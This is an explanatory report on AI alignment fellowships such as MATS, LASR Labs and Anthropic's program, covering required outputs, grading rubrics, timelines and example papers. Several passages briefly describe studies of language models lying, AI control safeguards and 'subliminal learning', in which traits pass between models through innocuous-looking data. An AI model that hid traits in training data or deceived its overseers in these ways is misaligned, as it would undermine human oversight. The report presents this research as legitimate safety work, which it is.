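# What AI alignment fellowships expect their participants to produce

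## The programs and the kinds of output they ask for

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. An alignment fellowship gives newcomers to the field a project and an experienced mentor for a few months. The mentors mostly work at AI companies, nonprofits, universities and government institutes, and the projects range from experiments on language models to mathematics and policy analysis. Applicants usually don't need a doctorate or earlier publications. Programs call their participants scholars, mentees, team members or fellows, and "fellow" here means any of them.

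Five programs show the range of what fellows may have to produce. MATS, LASR Labs and the Anthropic Fellows Program are full-time and pay a stipend. SPAR and AI Safety Camp are part-time and online, and most of their fellows fit the work around a job or degree.

### The five programs

MATS, short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, is a program of the nonprofit MATS Research. MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in its summer 2026 cohort, its largest until then. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the autumn cohort runs for 10 weeks, from September 28 to December 4, in Berkeley, California, and London. Fellows commit 40 hours a week, though MATS sometimes lets an exceptionally strong candidate with other duties do 20. For that cohort, MATS pays a stipend of $5,000 a month, covers housing, meals and travel, and provides another $8,000 a month for compute, the processing time used by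 AI experiments. The next cohort starts on January 19, 2027, and lasts 12 weeks, with a stipend that MATS puts at $6,400 a month.

Each MATS fellow has an independent project and meets a mentor for at least an hour a week. Fellows belong to a stream, a group formed around one or more mentors and their research agenda, and in some streams they work together. Practice varies, and most fellows at the Alignment Research Center, a small theory group in Berkeley, take on several projects during their stay. After the main program, fellows can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months with funding and continued mentorship. MATS reports that roughly 80% of applicants in recent cohorts received an extension.

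LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research Labs) puts its fellows into teams of three or four, each with a supervisor, and its own staff manage the work. LASR Labs told applicants that the summer 2026 round would run for 13 weeks, from July 20 to October 16. Fellows start without teams and spend an opening week, "week 0", examining a handful of possible projects and stating their preferences, which leaves 12 weeks for research and writing. The following round starts on January 11, 2027. Fellows in that round are expected to work in person in London, and LASR Labs offers them £15,000 for living expenses, along with food, office space and flights.

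Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has run its fellowship since early 2025, and more than 200 people have taken part. Fellows spend four months on questions close to the company's research priorities, choosing from ideas that its researchers pitch. For the cohorts that began in May and July 2026, Anthropic set a US stipend of $3,850 for a 40-hour week, plus about $15,000 a month for compute. The stipend is roughly $16,700 a month, more than three times what MATS pays in autumn 2026, although MATS fellows also get housing and meals. Constellation, a nonprofit in Berkeley, handles applications and runs the workspace there. The program has no standard team size. Two fellows, Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian, did a project on AI agents that exploit flaws in blockchain contracts, and a larger group wrote the paper on "subliminal learning", in which behavioral traits pass from one model to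 another through seemingly unrelated data.

Other AI companies have started similar programs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) describes one at OpenAI that runs from September 14, 2026, to February 5, 2027.

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is a program of the nonprofit Kairos. Its spring 2026 round ran from February 16 to May 16 with more than 130 projects, which SPAR called the largest round of any AI safety research fellowship up to then. In January, SPAR expected to hold its next round in the fall at the earliest. Fellows work between 5 and 20 hours a week. Mentors propose the projects and decide how many fellows, if any, to take. SPAR offers projects grants of up to $30,000 for research expenses, but in 2025 it told applicants that it did not pay mentees.

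AI Safety Camp held its eleventh edition from January to April 2026, with 27 public projects. A project lead, who needs only "some research experience", proposes a project, AI Safety Camp helps turn the idea into a plan, and the lead then picks the team. Team members must work 10 hours a week and attend weekly meetings. Each person may join only one team because, as an organizer told an applicant, people who had joined two in the past tended to drop out of one. Pay depends on donations. In its fundraising appeal, AI Safety Camp proposed paying $1,500 to each project lead and $1,000 to each team member if they said the money would help their work, with priority for those in low-income countries. Team size varies more than in the other programs. In the tenth edition, one team had three people and another had 23.

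Acceptance rates also differ. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), drawing on a guide posted to the forum LessWrong in May, puts them at about 3–10% for the selective full-time programs, closer to 20% for part-time remote ones, and 1.6% for Anthropic's. These figures are second-hand and probably reliable only for the rough order.

The programs give participants very different amounts of research time. An autumn MATS fellow has about 400 hours, an Anthropic fellow close to 700, and a SPAR fellow between 65 and 260. If a full-time week at LASR Labs is also 40 hours, a team of four has around 2,000 hours in total. A team of five at AI Safety Camp, with each person working 10 hours a week for three months, has about 650, slightly less than one Anthropic fellow. These totals include meetings, false starts and learning the tools, so participants have much less time to produce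 something an outsider can read.

### The forms an output can take

Some outputs stay largely inside the program. MATS fellows submit a research plan around the fifth week of a ten-week cohort, and MATS has it graded. The plan describes a project, the reasons for doing it and what the fellow intends to produce. SPAR uses "report" to mean a written account of progress or results. It requires reports to keep projects moving, and nobody outside the program needs to read them. Neither document goes through outside review, so each is ready by its due date.

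Talks and posters reach a wider audience and let fellows answer questions about their work. MATS ends with a symposium of talks and posters. SPAR ends with Demo Day, an online event with talks, posters and a career fair, open to people outside the program. According to SPAR's announcement, the December 2025 event showed more than 90 projects in Gather Town, a website where visitors walk around a virtual hall. The audience may well find a mistake, but no one has to approve the results beforehand, so fellows can present experiments they have only just finished.

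A forum post is a write-up on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or the EA Forum, the websites that host much of the informal discussion of AI safety. Anyone can read it. Moderators may look over a newcomer's first post, but they do not referee the research, and any checking happens in the comments after publication. A finished draft can be online within the hour. Writing the draft takes anywhere from an afternoon for a short note to weeks for a full account of a set of experiments.

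A preprint is an academic paper that its authors post publicly without waiting for peer review. It includes a review of earlier work, a description of methods and a list of references. Most preprints in this field go to arXiv, a free online repository whose moderators check that a submission is on topic and looks like scholarly work, but not whether its results are right. The paper usually appears within a few days, and by then often only the co-authors and the mentor have reviewed the experiments.

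Workshop and conference papers go to reviewers. A workshop is a one-day or two-day meeting on a narrow subject, attached to a large conference. Its papers are often shorter, its reviewers tend to accept work in progress, and authors commonly hear back in about a month. The main machine learning conferences, such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, assign several reviewers to each paper, let authors reply to the reviews, and reject most submissions. At NeurIPS, authors typically submit in May, learn the decision in September and present in December. A fellow who starts a project in June and submits the following May will therefore present the results about 18 months after starting. Authors can share the work before then, and many post a preprint on the day they submit.

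A fellowship can be long enough to produce a workshop paper. At AI Safety Camp's tenth edition, a team testing methods for detecting deception in language models started in early January 2025 and submitted a paper to a workshop about six weeks later, in mid-February. The team then spent two more months on follow-up experiments. A conference decision, however, would rarely arrive before a three-month program ends.

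Some outputs are not documents about research. OpenAI accepts a dataset or a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for measuring AI models) in place of a paper. AI Safety Camp (2025) listed results from its tenth edition that included a course on legal liability for AI, recorded lectures, a collection of more than 1,000 invented moral dilemmas, and a campaign in which members handed out flyers in San Francisco. Such work has no common system of review and is hard to count alongside papers.

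### Required, intended and counted outputs

A required output is something every fellow or team must submit or present to complete the program. An intended output is something the program says it aims for but does not require for completion. A counted output is something the program or an outside evaluator tallies when reporting results. At MATS, the required outputs differ from the counted ones. Fellows must submit a research plan and present at the symposium, but MATS does not count plans or talks on its front page. It lists more than 215 research publications there, none of which fellows had to produce to finish the program.

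The programs do not always clearly separate the output they require from the output they intend. MATS says that fellows "traditionally" submit the plan and present, which is weaker than a requirement. OpenAI "expects" each fellow to produce something substantive, which could be a condition or a strong hope. LASR Labs is firmer, since its teams write a paper and submit it. Even there, the requirement can only cover what the team controls, such as putting a preprint online or sending a paper to a workshop, because the workshop's reviewers decide whether to accept it.

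In spring 2025, SPAR required a midterm and a final report so that fellows and mentors would come away with "legible outputs", and left the poster session optional. Its 2026 terms for mentors instead refer to regular written reports. SPAR presents Demo Day to applicants as a normal stage of the program and says that most projects lead to published papers or preprints. These papers help attract people to SPAR, but a fellow can finish without one.

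The closing presentation is the closest thing AI Safety Camp has to a common requirement. The 2026 edition ends with final presentations at an online conference, according to Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker's event listing, *AI Safety Camp 11 (AISC11)*. After an earlier edition, AI Safety Camp reported that all 14 teams had presented at the final weekend and that some had since published a paper or a post.

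| Program and round | Length | Hours per week | Team size | Required output | Intended output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | 40 | Usually one; some streams collaborate | Research plan midway; presentation at the symposium | Varies by mentor; a paper in some streams |
| LASR Labs, summer 2026 | 13 weeks | Full-time | 3–4 | A paper, released as a preprint or submitted to a workshop or conference | A published result |
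| Anthropic Fellows Program, July 2026 | 4 months | 40 | No standard size | None specified in the call | A public output, such as a paper |
| SPAR, spring 2026 | 3 months | 5–20 | Mentor decides | Regular written reports | Demo Day talk or poster; a paper or preprint |
| AI Safety Camp, January–April 2026 | 3 months | 10 | Varies; 3 to 23 in 2025 | Closing presentation | Varies by project |

One piece of work can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a fellow in a ten-week program wants to know whether a simple classifier can tell from a language model's internal activity when the model is lying. The program requires a closing talk and hopes for a workshop paper. By the eighth week, the classifier works on one model but fails on a second, and the fellow does not yet know why. She completes the program by giving the talk, which includes the failure. She does not submit a paper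 to the workshop, whose deadline is a week later, because she does not think the result is ready.

In January she writes up the experiments, including the unexplained failure, and posts them on LessWrong. In March the program surveys its former fellows and asks whether they have "published research" from their project. She answers yes, and the program counts her as a published fellow. If the program had asked only about papers, she would have answered no. Suppose she explains the failure over the summer and posts a preprint in September. If the program asked about papers in October, she would answer yes.

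## MATS: a graded research plan and a closing presentation

MATS calls the research plan and the closing presentation milestones. In 2023 and 2024, it estimated that the plan takes 5 to 8 hours and the presentation 3 or 4, which together is 2 or 3% of a ten-week program. Fellows spend most of the remaining time on research, and they agree with their mentors on what form the results should take.

### The research plan

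MATS's *Research Plan* (2024), the assignment sheet for the summer 2024 cohort, gives the most detailed account of the plan. Fellows had to submit about 2 to 5 pages by July 19, starting with a project description of at most 120 characters and an abstract of at most 1,000. They then had to present a threat model, which explains how advanced AI could cause serious harm, and a theory of change, which explains how the project might make that harm less likely. They also had to explain how the project could fail and why they had chosen it. They ended with the experiments and outputs they planned for the program, and a short outline of what they would do afterwards if the work succeeded.

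MATS let fellows write their plans in bullet points, leave questions open and submit one plan as a team. Fellows could publish the plan on LessWrong, but MATS did not ask them to. Anyone who thought a plan would contain dangerous information could arrange a different format with the staff.

MATS modelled the plan on an ideal application to the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that supports work on risks to humanity's long-term future. At the time, fellows who wanted to continue after the main program usually needed a grant from outside MATS, and they could reuse much of the plan when they applied for one. In winter 2023–24, 42 fellows applied to the fund for money to continue, and 30 got it. At the start of that program, 69% of fellows felt unconfident about submitting a grant proposal, and by the end 82% felt confident. Fellows were rating themselves, and one of the fund's grantmakers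 had also run a workshop for them, so the plan probably accounts for only part of the increase.

Graders score each plan out of 100. The table shows how the 2024 rubric divides the points, along with the median scores from winter 2023–24, when MATS used the same division.

| Part of the plan | Points | What graders look for | Median score, winter 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | 20 | How important, solvable and neglected the problem is | 15 |
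| Theory of change | 40 | A believable route from the research to lower risk; likely failures and possible misuse; openness about assumptions | 32 |
| Planned activities and outputs | 40 | Specific experiments and outputs; enough time and resources; a timeline | 32 |

The median total that winter was 76. The graders were ten MATS alumni hired by the program, who knew the field but not necessarily the fellow's own topic.

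A fellow can earn 60 of the 100 points by explaining why the project matters and what could go wrong. Publication comes up only in the last part, where graders check whether the proposal includes "specific outputs/goals", such as the submission of a paper or report, a LessWrong post, policy memos, talks and white papers. They also check whether the outputs would give enough information to judge the project's success, and how the timeline would change if the research failed.

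### Two versions of one plan

Suppose the fellow from the earlier example, who wants to know whether a simple classifier can detect when a language model is lying, belongs to the summer 2024 cohort. The rubric does not divide the last 40 points, so suppose also that her grader assigns 20 to specific and measurable work, 10 to work she can realistically finish, and 10 to the timeline.

In her first draft she promises to "explore" whether classifiers can detect lies and to share what she learns. The grader can see the topic but finds no model, test or product, and gives her 6 of the 20 points. The grader can't tell whether the project fits into the program because she doesn't say how much work she has in mind, so she gets 4 of the 10 points for fit. The draft has no dates, so she gets nothing for the timeline, and her total is 10 out of 40.

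In the second version, she will train the classifier on one model by August 2 and test it on 500 statements that were not in its training data. She will repeat the test on a second model by August 16, publish a LessWrong post by August 30 and submit a workshop paper by September 20. If the classifier fails on the second model, she will describe the failure in the post and drop the paper. The grader now gives the plan 35 points: 18 for specific work, 9 for the timeline, and 8 for realism because the paper looks a little ambitious.

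She has gained 25 points without changing the research question. Much of the gain comes from the experiments and the fallback, and she would have kept that part without promising to publish anything. If she replaced the post and the paper with a symposium talk and a written report on the same dates, the grader would have no reason to lower the score, since MATS includes talks and reports among its examples. If she promised a full conference paper by August 30, the score for realism would probably fall. Graders look for an output that someone could check on a given date, and it doesn't have to be a publication.

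A fellow can complete the milestone without ever writing the paper she promised in her plan. Graders score the plan about halfway through the program, before anyone knows whether she will finish the paper, and MATS told fellows that their work could deviate from the plan.

### From talks to posters

The assignment sheet for the closing presentation, MATS's *Scholar Symposium Talk* (2023), dates from a year earlier. It set ten-minute slots on September 1, 2023, with about five minutes for the talk and five for questions. MATS planned to stop speakers at ten minutes even if they hadn't finished. Every fellow had to give a talk by default, though research groups could present together. The talk had to cover what the fellow had done and found, why it mattered for AI safety and, where relevant, what research should follow.

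Audience members scored the talks, and each fellow presenting in person had to score at least two others. Content counted for 50 points, the reasons for the research for 30 and style for 20, with five grades from "Poor" to "Amazing". To get the top grade for content, a fellow had to explain the project thoroughly, relate the findings to its goals and set out future directions. The top grade for reasons required a plausible threat model, a full theory of change and a careful treatment of risks. Fellows got no credit in any of the grades for a paper or post. MATS also allowed them to present incomplete results.

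MATS described the plans and talks together as an "internal impact metric", meaning it used the scores to judge how well the program was working. The talks didn't affect who entered the extension phase that year. But MATS warned that employees of the Long-Term Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and other funders might attend, and that the presentation could help or harm a funding application. Some people in the audience might also be hiring.

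In winter 2023–24, the median presentation scored 86 out of 100. Fellows, alumni, MATS staff and researchers from the San Francisco Bay Area graded the talks, which received 15 evaluations on average and at least 4 each. The median was ten points higher than the one for research plans, but the two are hard to compare because the plans had different graders and a different rubric. Many of the presentation graders were also scoring friends they had worked alongside for ten weeks.

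MATS later replaced the talk with a poster for most fellows. *Program Overview*, its page for the winter 2024–25 cohort, still describes a brief presentation, but its call for the summer 2025 cohort (MATS, 2025) made the second milestone a ten-minute poster presentation. *MATS 8.0 Research Projects* (Michala, Filan and Kidd, 2025) reports that all 98 fellows contributed to the posters at that cohort's symposium on August 22, and that MATS also invited 10 teams to give spotlight talks. The program's growth may explain the change. Ten-minute talks by 98 fellows would take more than 16 hours, and the 63 fellows of winter 2023–24 had already needed two days.

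MATS used the same format for the winter 2026 cohort of 87 fellows. At the symposium on March 28, several teams gave spotlight talks and every fellow contributed to the poster session (MATS, 2026). MATS sorted the posters into six subjects, with 17 on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), 13 on oversight and control, 8 on governance and 16 on the other three. With 54 posters for 87 fellows, many fellows must have shared one.

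In both cohorts, the spotlight talks drew on the research plans from the middle of the program. MATS may have chosen the teams for the quality of their plans, or it may just have asked them to speak about the projects in those plans. If it chose them for quality, a good plan also helps a fellow get a spotlight talk.

After the March symposium, MATS put the posters in an online gallery and recordings of the spotlight talks on YouTube, so a fellow can leave with a public record of the project without writing a paper or a forum post. A poster has much less room than a paper to explain methods, but other researchers can find it and contact the people who made it.

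### Whether MATS still grades the plan

MATS had reviewers score the plans in at least three more cohorts after 2024: winter 2024–25, summer 2025 and winter 2026. The evidence is *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, an analysis that appears to come from inside MATS (the initials stand for names that MATS has given the plan). It belongs to a larger set of analyses, dated May 10, that MATS (2026) compiled from anonymized records to help redesign its admissions. Its figures deserve some caution because it is unsigned and outsiders can't check the records, but an analysis of grades from three cohorts is still strong evidence that MATS kept grading.

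The analysis compares the plan scores with mentors' ratings of the same fellows. According to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. The rubric for plans changed between cohorts, so the analyst compared only how the two sets of scores ranked fellows. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.23 for 72 fellows in winter 2024–25, 0.11 for 98 in summer 2025 and 0.06 for 86 in winter 2026.

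Plan scores were no better at predicting who would publish. The correlation between a fellow's score and having any publication was 0.08, −0.03 and 0.04 in the same three cohorts. The last figure is very weak evidence, because the winter 2026 fellows had presented their posters only six weeks before the analysis. The winter 2024–25 fellows had had more than a year to publish, but the comparison included only 76 of them, so their result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.3. A strong link between a good plan and a later publication is unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

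In its analysis, MATS offers two plausible explanations for the weak link between plan grades and mentors' ratings. Both sets of scores are noisy, and noise alone would pull the correlation towards zero. Graders and mentors also look at different things. A grader reads a few pages about why a project might reduce risk, while a mentor sees every week how the fellow debugs code and responds to failed experiments. MATS recommends keeping the plan as an exercise for fellows and using mentors' ratings to judge their performance.

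MATS still planned to have reviewers assess the milestones in summer 2026. In January, MATS (2026) told applicants for that cohort that the first milestone had previously been a "Project Proposal or Research Plan", and that reviewers would use the milestones when deciding who could stay for the extension. The autumn 2026 fellows won't reach the middle of their program until about the end of October, but MATS will probably have their plans reviewed too, possibly with another new rubric.

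### What mentors add

All fellows have the same milestones, but their daily work depends on their stream. Mentors choose or approve the projects, and some have a clear idea of what the projects should produce.

The expectation of a paper is strongest in the "megastream", a group of mentors in the summer 2026 cohort who worked on experiments with language models. At the start, researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and other organizations pitched dozens of projects. Fellows had about a week to try some out before stating their preferences, and from the second week each worked on an assigned project. MATS told applicants that fellows in this stream often get funding and mentorship afterwards to finish the project, "usually leading to a (co-)first author paper". In machine learning, the first author normally did most of the work, and co-first authors share that credit.

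The paper in that description comes from fellows who stay on after the main program to finish their research. MATS used the same wording for the "Anthropic Stream" in autumn 2026. The wording describes what has usually happened to fellows who continued, though an applicant could easily read it as a promise or a demand. A fellow who leaves after ten weeks with a plan and a poster has met all of MATS's requirements.

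Some streams aim at different results. One of the autumn 2026 biosecurity streams studies physical defenses against engineered pathogens. Its mentors want to inform decisions about stockpiling protective equipment, and they hope fellows will look for ways to use the findings, for instance by starting an organization. They expect a research output, but a paper would miss much of its purpose if no one in charge of a stockpile read it. Another stream's main product is a set of cybersecurity benchmarks. In a third, the mentors build on *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, and fellows can write further scenarios or study how to influence the important decisions in the original one.

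Choosing a question can take longer in the theory streams. In a summer 2026 stream on agent foundations, which studies the mathematics and philosophy of reasoning and goal-directed systems, the aim was to settle on a topic by the second week. In a winter 2026 theory stream, George Robinson of MATS has fellows try several problems and work almost entirely on one by the third week. A fellow in a ten-week cohort who chose a problem in week three would have about two weeks to work on it before the plan was due. Naming a paper and a date would be difficult at that point, and a realistic plan might promise a talk and a list of partial results.

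Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, has candidates do some of the work before the program starts. For summer 2026, he planned a five-week online exploration phase from February 2 to March 6, according to *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025). It would take about 32 candidates, only some of whom would go on to the full program. When he ran a similar phase before the winter 2023–24 cohort, he accepted 30 people and took 10 of them further, mainly based on a two-week research sprint done in pairs. The successful pairs continued their sprint projects at MATS, so they arrived with some results while other fellows were still choosing a topic.

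Mentors also differ in how closely they supervise. In summer 2026, the mentor of one stream on AI control (safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to get around them) reviewed fellows' research logs every week and encouraged daily updates. Arthur Conmy, who supervised interpretability projects in the same cohort, told applicants that "executing fast on projects is highly important" but also valued a good sense of what to do next. A biosecurity mentor in autumn 2026 offered two half-hour meetings a week, gave fellows wide freedom to choose a project, and warned that he would not debug code. These habits probably affect what fellows produce more than the milestones do, because a mentor who reads the results every week can suggest writing them up as soon as they look solid.

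### Entry to the extension phase

The extension begins about two weeks after the main program. In January 2026, MATS said that about 75% of fellows continue into the extension and that it accounts for roughly 60% of all the time fellows spend at MATS. Those figures are consistent with a six-month extension, which would make up about 62% of a cohort's total time if three-quarters of fellows stayed on after the twelve-week program. Longer stays would raise the share. Most fellows therefore produce the plan and the poster early in their time at MATS.

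In 2024, MATS called the mentor's assessment the primary measure for deciding who could stay, and told fellows to assume that the mentor would take the plan into account. The plan could therefore help a fellow through both the outside reviewers' grade and the mentor's assessment.

For the four-month extension that began in April 2024, MATS considered mentors' endorsements, the graded plans and whether fellows had secured independent funding, usually from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. It accepted 36 of the 50 fellows who applied. A fellow with an enthusiastic mentor but no grant could have trouble staying, so a plan that also served as a grant application was especially useful.

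Since then, MATS has taken over the funding. Its *Frequently asked questions* tells current applicants that MATS will arrange a stipend, housing and compute for the extension. MATS bases the decision on a strong research project, the mentor's endorsement and other information about the fellow. Fellows still write about threat models and theories of change, but they no longer need to persuade an outside funder to stay.

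The role of the two milestones has also changed. In 2023, the decision could depend on the plan but not on the talk. For summer 2025, MATS relied largely on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the plan, in which reviewers and fellows don't know each other's identities. For summer 2026, MATS extended the double-blind review to the program's "milestones", and the plural suggests that the poster now counts too.

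A blind review helps a fellow whose mentor is little known or rarely available, since the reviewer sees only the work. It probably changes the outcome in a minority of cases, because MATS accepts most fellows who apply and mentors tend to support their fellows. When MATS asked mentors in winter 2023–24 how strongly each fellow should receive support to continue, the average rating was 8.1 out of 10. A weak plan is most likely to matter for a fellow whose mentor is lukewarm, so she has a good reason to make the outputs in her plan concrete, though she doesn't need to have published any of them.

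Publication becomes a goal once the extension starts. MATS designed the 2024 extension to help fellows turn their findings into publications and plan their careers. Its research managers, staff who help fellows organize their work, met fellows weekly and put much of their effort into conference submissions. Many fellows told MATS that ten weeks had been enough to build momentum but not to get close to publishable results. Some said the extension was often the only part of MATS in which they produced work outsiders could read. These accounts come from surveys and interviews with about half of the 36 fellows, all of whom had chosen to stay, so they leave out anyone who was satisfied with a shorter project.

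MATS set few formal deadlines for fellows in the 2024 extension. Many organized their work around the NeurIPS submission date on May 22 and the deadline for an interpretability workshop a week later. Afterwards, MATS considered adding optional project milestones to match such dates.

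## LASR Labs and the lab-run fellowships: a paper as the goal

LASR Labs expects every team to write a paper before the program ends, whereas MATS fellows who write one often finish it after the main program. Anthropic and OpenAI, which run fellowships alongside their own research, also list a paper first among the results they hope for, but they give fellows more freedom to produce something else.

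### Thirteen weeks and one paper

LASR fellows spend week 0 judging the proposed projects and asking how each might reduce risks from advanced AI. LASR Labs treats the choice of question as part of the research, and tells applicants for the January 2027 round that two equally well-executed projects "can differ enormously in how much they matter".

LASR also warns that learning to recognize a promising project often takes many years. One week can't replace that experience, but every project on the list fellows choose from addresses a concrete threat model, so they are less likely to pick something pointless than if they had to invent a topic. Before they run their first experiment, LASR fellows do much of the thinking that MATS requires halfway through its program, when fellows defend their threat model in a graded plan.

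The team spends the other 12 weeks on the paper, which it can submit as a preprint, workshop paper or conference paper. A preprint is enough, so the team needs at least a full manuscript that it is willing to put online by April 9.

LASR runs workshops on writing, engineering and research, and advises teams on automating parts of their work. It also offers career coaching and "accountability and productivity assistance". In 2024, when it offered a slightly different list of support, LASR told applicants that everything except the accountability was optional.

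LASR argues that a full-time team of three or four can do work rigorous enough for an academic paper. This is plausible, since two people can run experiments while a third checks their code and a fourth drafts the review of earlier work. But the team also loses time to coordination, and one person who falls behind can delay the team's only paper.

### From "paper and accompanying blog post" to "research output"

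The summer 2024 round was a little shorter, running 12 weeks from July 1 to September 20. Fellows examined about 12 projects in the first week, which left 11 weeks for research and writing. LASR Labs planned for teams of four and told applicants they would work together to publish "a paper and accompanying blog post". In a later call, with an October 27 deadline, LASR Labs had moved to 13 weeks and teams of three or four.

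In August 2026, LASR described the program as "built for research output" and no longer mentioned a blog post. It still described the central task in the same words as in 2024: teams would write a paper and then submit it as a preprint, workshop paper or conference paper.

LASR Labs now emphasizes the paper more when it recruits applicants. In its call for the summer 2026 round, it first recommended the program to people who wanted a job on a technical safety team, then said it would "also be a good fit" for someone hoping to publish in academia. In the following call, it presented the paper as a way to get such a job. It also contrasted itself with programs organized around individual mentorship or open-ended exploration.

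LASR still publishes blog posts, though a team in the January round can finish the program without writing one. Its LessWrong account posted *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, which describes experiments in which ordinary-looking text passed a positive attitude towards New York City, Stalin or Catholicism from one family of language models to another.

### Why LASR asks for a paper

LASR makes a paper the goal because it wants to help fellows move into full-time AI safety work by giving them "a published result and evidence that you can do research". Its past fellows include undergraduates, engineers with a decade at Google, and people with doctorates in chemistry or physics who had never worked directly on AI safety. An employer who wants to know whether a chemist can run experiments on language models can read the chemist's paper and, if the team has released its code, rerun some of the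 experiments.

The paper is good evidence that a team can finish a project, but weaker evidence about any one member, because three or four people share the work with guidance from an experienced supervisor. A hiring manager would need an interview or a reference to find out who designed the experiments and who fixed the code. The "published result" may be only a preprint, which could surprise an employer from a field where "published" means peer-reviewed.

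LASR notes that hiring managers also look for research taste, the ability to tell which questions are worth pursuing. A paper is weaker evidence of taste when its authors picked the question from a short list. Week 0 may well improve a fellow's taste, but she would have to show that in some other way, such as by explaining her choice in an interview.

### Anthropic's aim in 2024 and 2026

In 2024, Anthropic announced a pilot fellowship in which 10 to 15 fellows would work full-time for six months. By the end, it wrote, "we aim for every Fellow to have produced a (co-)first authored research paper".

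That aim was ambitious because it covered every fellow and specified the form of the output, the fellow's place among the authors and the date. Anthropic would have missed it if one fellow out of 15 had left without a paper, or had spent six months doing excellent work as the third author of someone else's. But Anthropic didn't make the paper a condition of completing the program or ask for acceptance by a conference or journal. A fellow who had "produced" a finished manuscript would have met the aim even before it was public.

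For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered four months of research "with the goal of producing a public output (e.g. a paper submission)". In its latest call, it describes the aim as "public outputs, like a paper". The next cohort starts in January 2027.

A fellow could also meet the newer goal with a forum post, an open-source tool or a public dataset. Anthropic no longer mentions the order of authors, and two fellows who work on one project can share one output. But the newer goal is stricter in requiring the output to be public. A finished paper kept inside Anthropic would have met the 2024 aim but does not meet this one.

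"Paper submission" is a slightly awkward example of a public output because some conferences keep submissions confidential during review. A fellow who only submitted to one of these would have nothing public to show for several months unless she also posted a preprint.

Fellows also have less time, about 700 hours in the current program compared with about 1,040 in the earlier one (six months at 40 hours a week). Most still write papers, and Anthropic told applicants for the 2026 cohorts that over 80% of earlier fellows had produced one.

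The program has also expanded beyond safety research. USC Viterbi's *Apply today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists five tracks for January, including one on the performance of machine learning systems and one on economics and policy at the Anthropic Institute. The call for safety fellows is the source of the wording about public outputs, and Anthropic may expect something different from economics fellows.

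### Two papers from start to publication

Two well-known papers show how long the steps can take. Both were much more successful than a typical fellowship project, so their dates are a better guide to the order of events than to what an average fellow will achieve.

| Step | LASR Labs team | Anthropic fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Program starts | July 1, 2024 | Mid-March 2025, as planned |
| First public version | September 2024 | July 20, 2025 |
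| Program ends | September 20, 2024 | About mid-September 2025, as planned |
| Workshop | NeurIPS workshop, December 2024 | None identified |
| Conference or journal | NeurIPS, December 4, 2025 | *Nature*, April 15, 2026 |

The LASR team studied sparse autoencoders, tools that break a language model's internal activity into thousands of components called latents. Researchers hope each latent will track one recognizable thing, so they can see what a model is representing. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues tested this hope in *A is for Absorption* (2024) on a deliberately simple task, identifying the first letter of a word, where they could check every answer against the spelling.

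They found a latent that seemed to track words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines how many S-words it catches with how rarely it activates on other words, was 0.81 out of 1. But the latent stayed inactive on the word "short". A different latent, which tracks "short" itself, carried the first-letter information instead.

To confirm this, the team switched off latents one at a time and measured how much the model's preference for the correct letter fell. Switching off the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. The effect vanished when the team removed the part of that latent that pointed towards "starts with S" before switching it off. Chanin and colleagues called the problem feature absorption. It matters for safety because someone might, for example, use a latent to watch for deception and never learn that it misses certain cases.

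The first version was about as broad as one might expect from 11 weeks of work. The team used one model, the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, and a set of autoencoders that Google DeepMind had already released. It chose some thresholds by inspecting the data, and it warned that its measure probably underestimated absorption and didn't work in the model's later layers. These limits matter, but readers can see them and decide how much to trust the result.

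*A is for Absorption* appeared in September 2024, either during the program or within ten days of its end. The team also released its code and an interactive website for exploring the results, and its summary of the paper on LessWrong was the blog post that LASR had promised that year. All four fellows on the author list contributed equally, so each left with a co-first-authored paper, which Anthropic later set as its aim for every fellow.

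Chanin and colleagues then took the work to a NeurIPS workshop on interpretable AI. In the abstract of that version, they traced the problem to the way autoencoders reward sparsity (using as few latents as possible at once) when two features tend to occur together. In the first version, they had offered this as a likely explanation.

A year later, Chanin and colleagues gave a talk on the paper at the main NeurIPS conference, which offers talks to only a small share of accepted papers. By then they had added a sixth author, Satvik Golechha, and revised the abstract to emphasize hierarchies of features, such as "math" and the narrower "algebra". The conference came seventeen months after the program started. If the team had released nothing until then, its members would have spent more than a year looking for jobs without a public result.

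The Anthropic fellows Alex Cloud and Minh Le worked at a similar speed. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025), written with six co-authors from Anthropic and other organizations, describes experiments in which a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a liking for owls, wrote sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to like owls too. In these experiments, this happened only when both models started from the same base model. In the later LASR write-up, researchers set out to test this limit with ordinary text.

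Language Log's *Like learning physics by watching Einstein do yoga* dates the preprint to July 20, 2025. Anthropic published an account on its Alignment Science Blog two days later, and Cloud and colleagues also posted it on the Alignment Forum. Neither version gives the project's start date. If Cloud and Le joined the first cohort on the planned date in mid-March, they finished the preprint in about 18 weeks, with roughly two months of the program left.

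*Nature* published the paper on April 15, 2026, according to a Japanese summary of the article (Nature Asia, 2026). That was almost nine months after the preprint and about 13 months after the planned start. The authors still described the traits they had tested as simple and called for more work on how complex traits might pass between models.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first safety fellows have 21 weeks for their projects. OpenAI (2026) expects them to produce "a substantial research output" by the end, "such as a paper, benchmark, or dataset". In longer terms quoted in Dawan Africa's *OpenAI announces safety fellowship to advance AI alignment and robustness*, OpenAI says the output will "usually" take one of these forms, with a paper submission in place of a paper.

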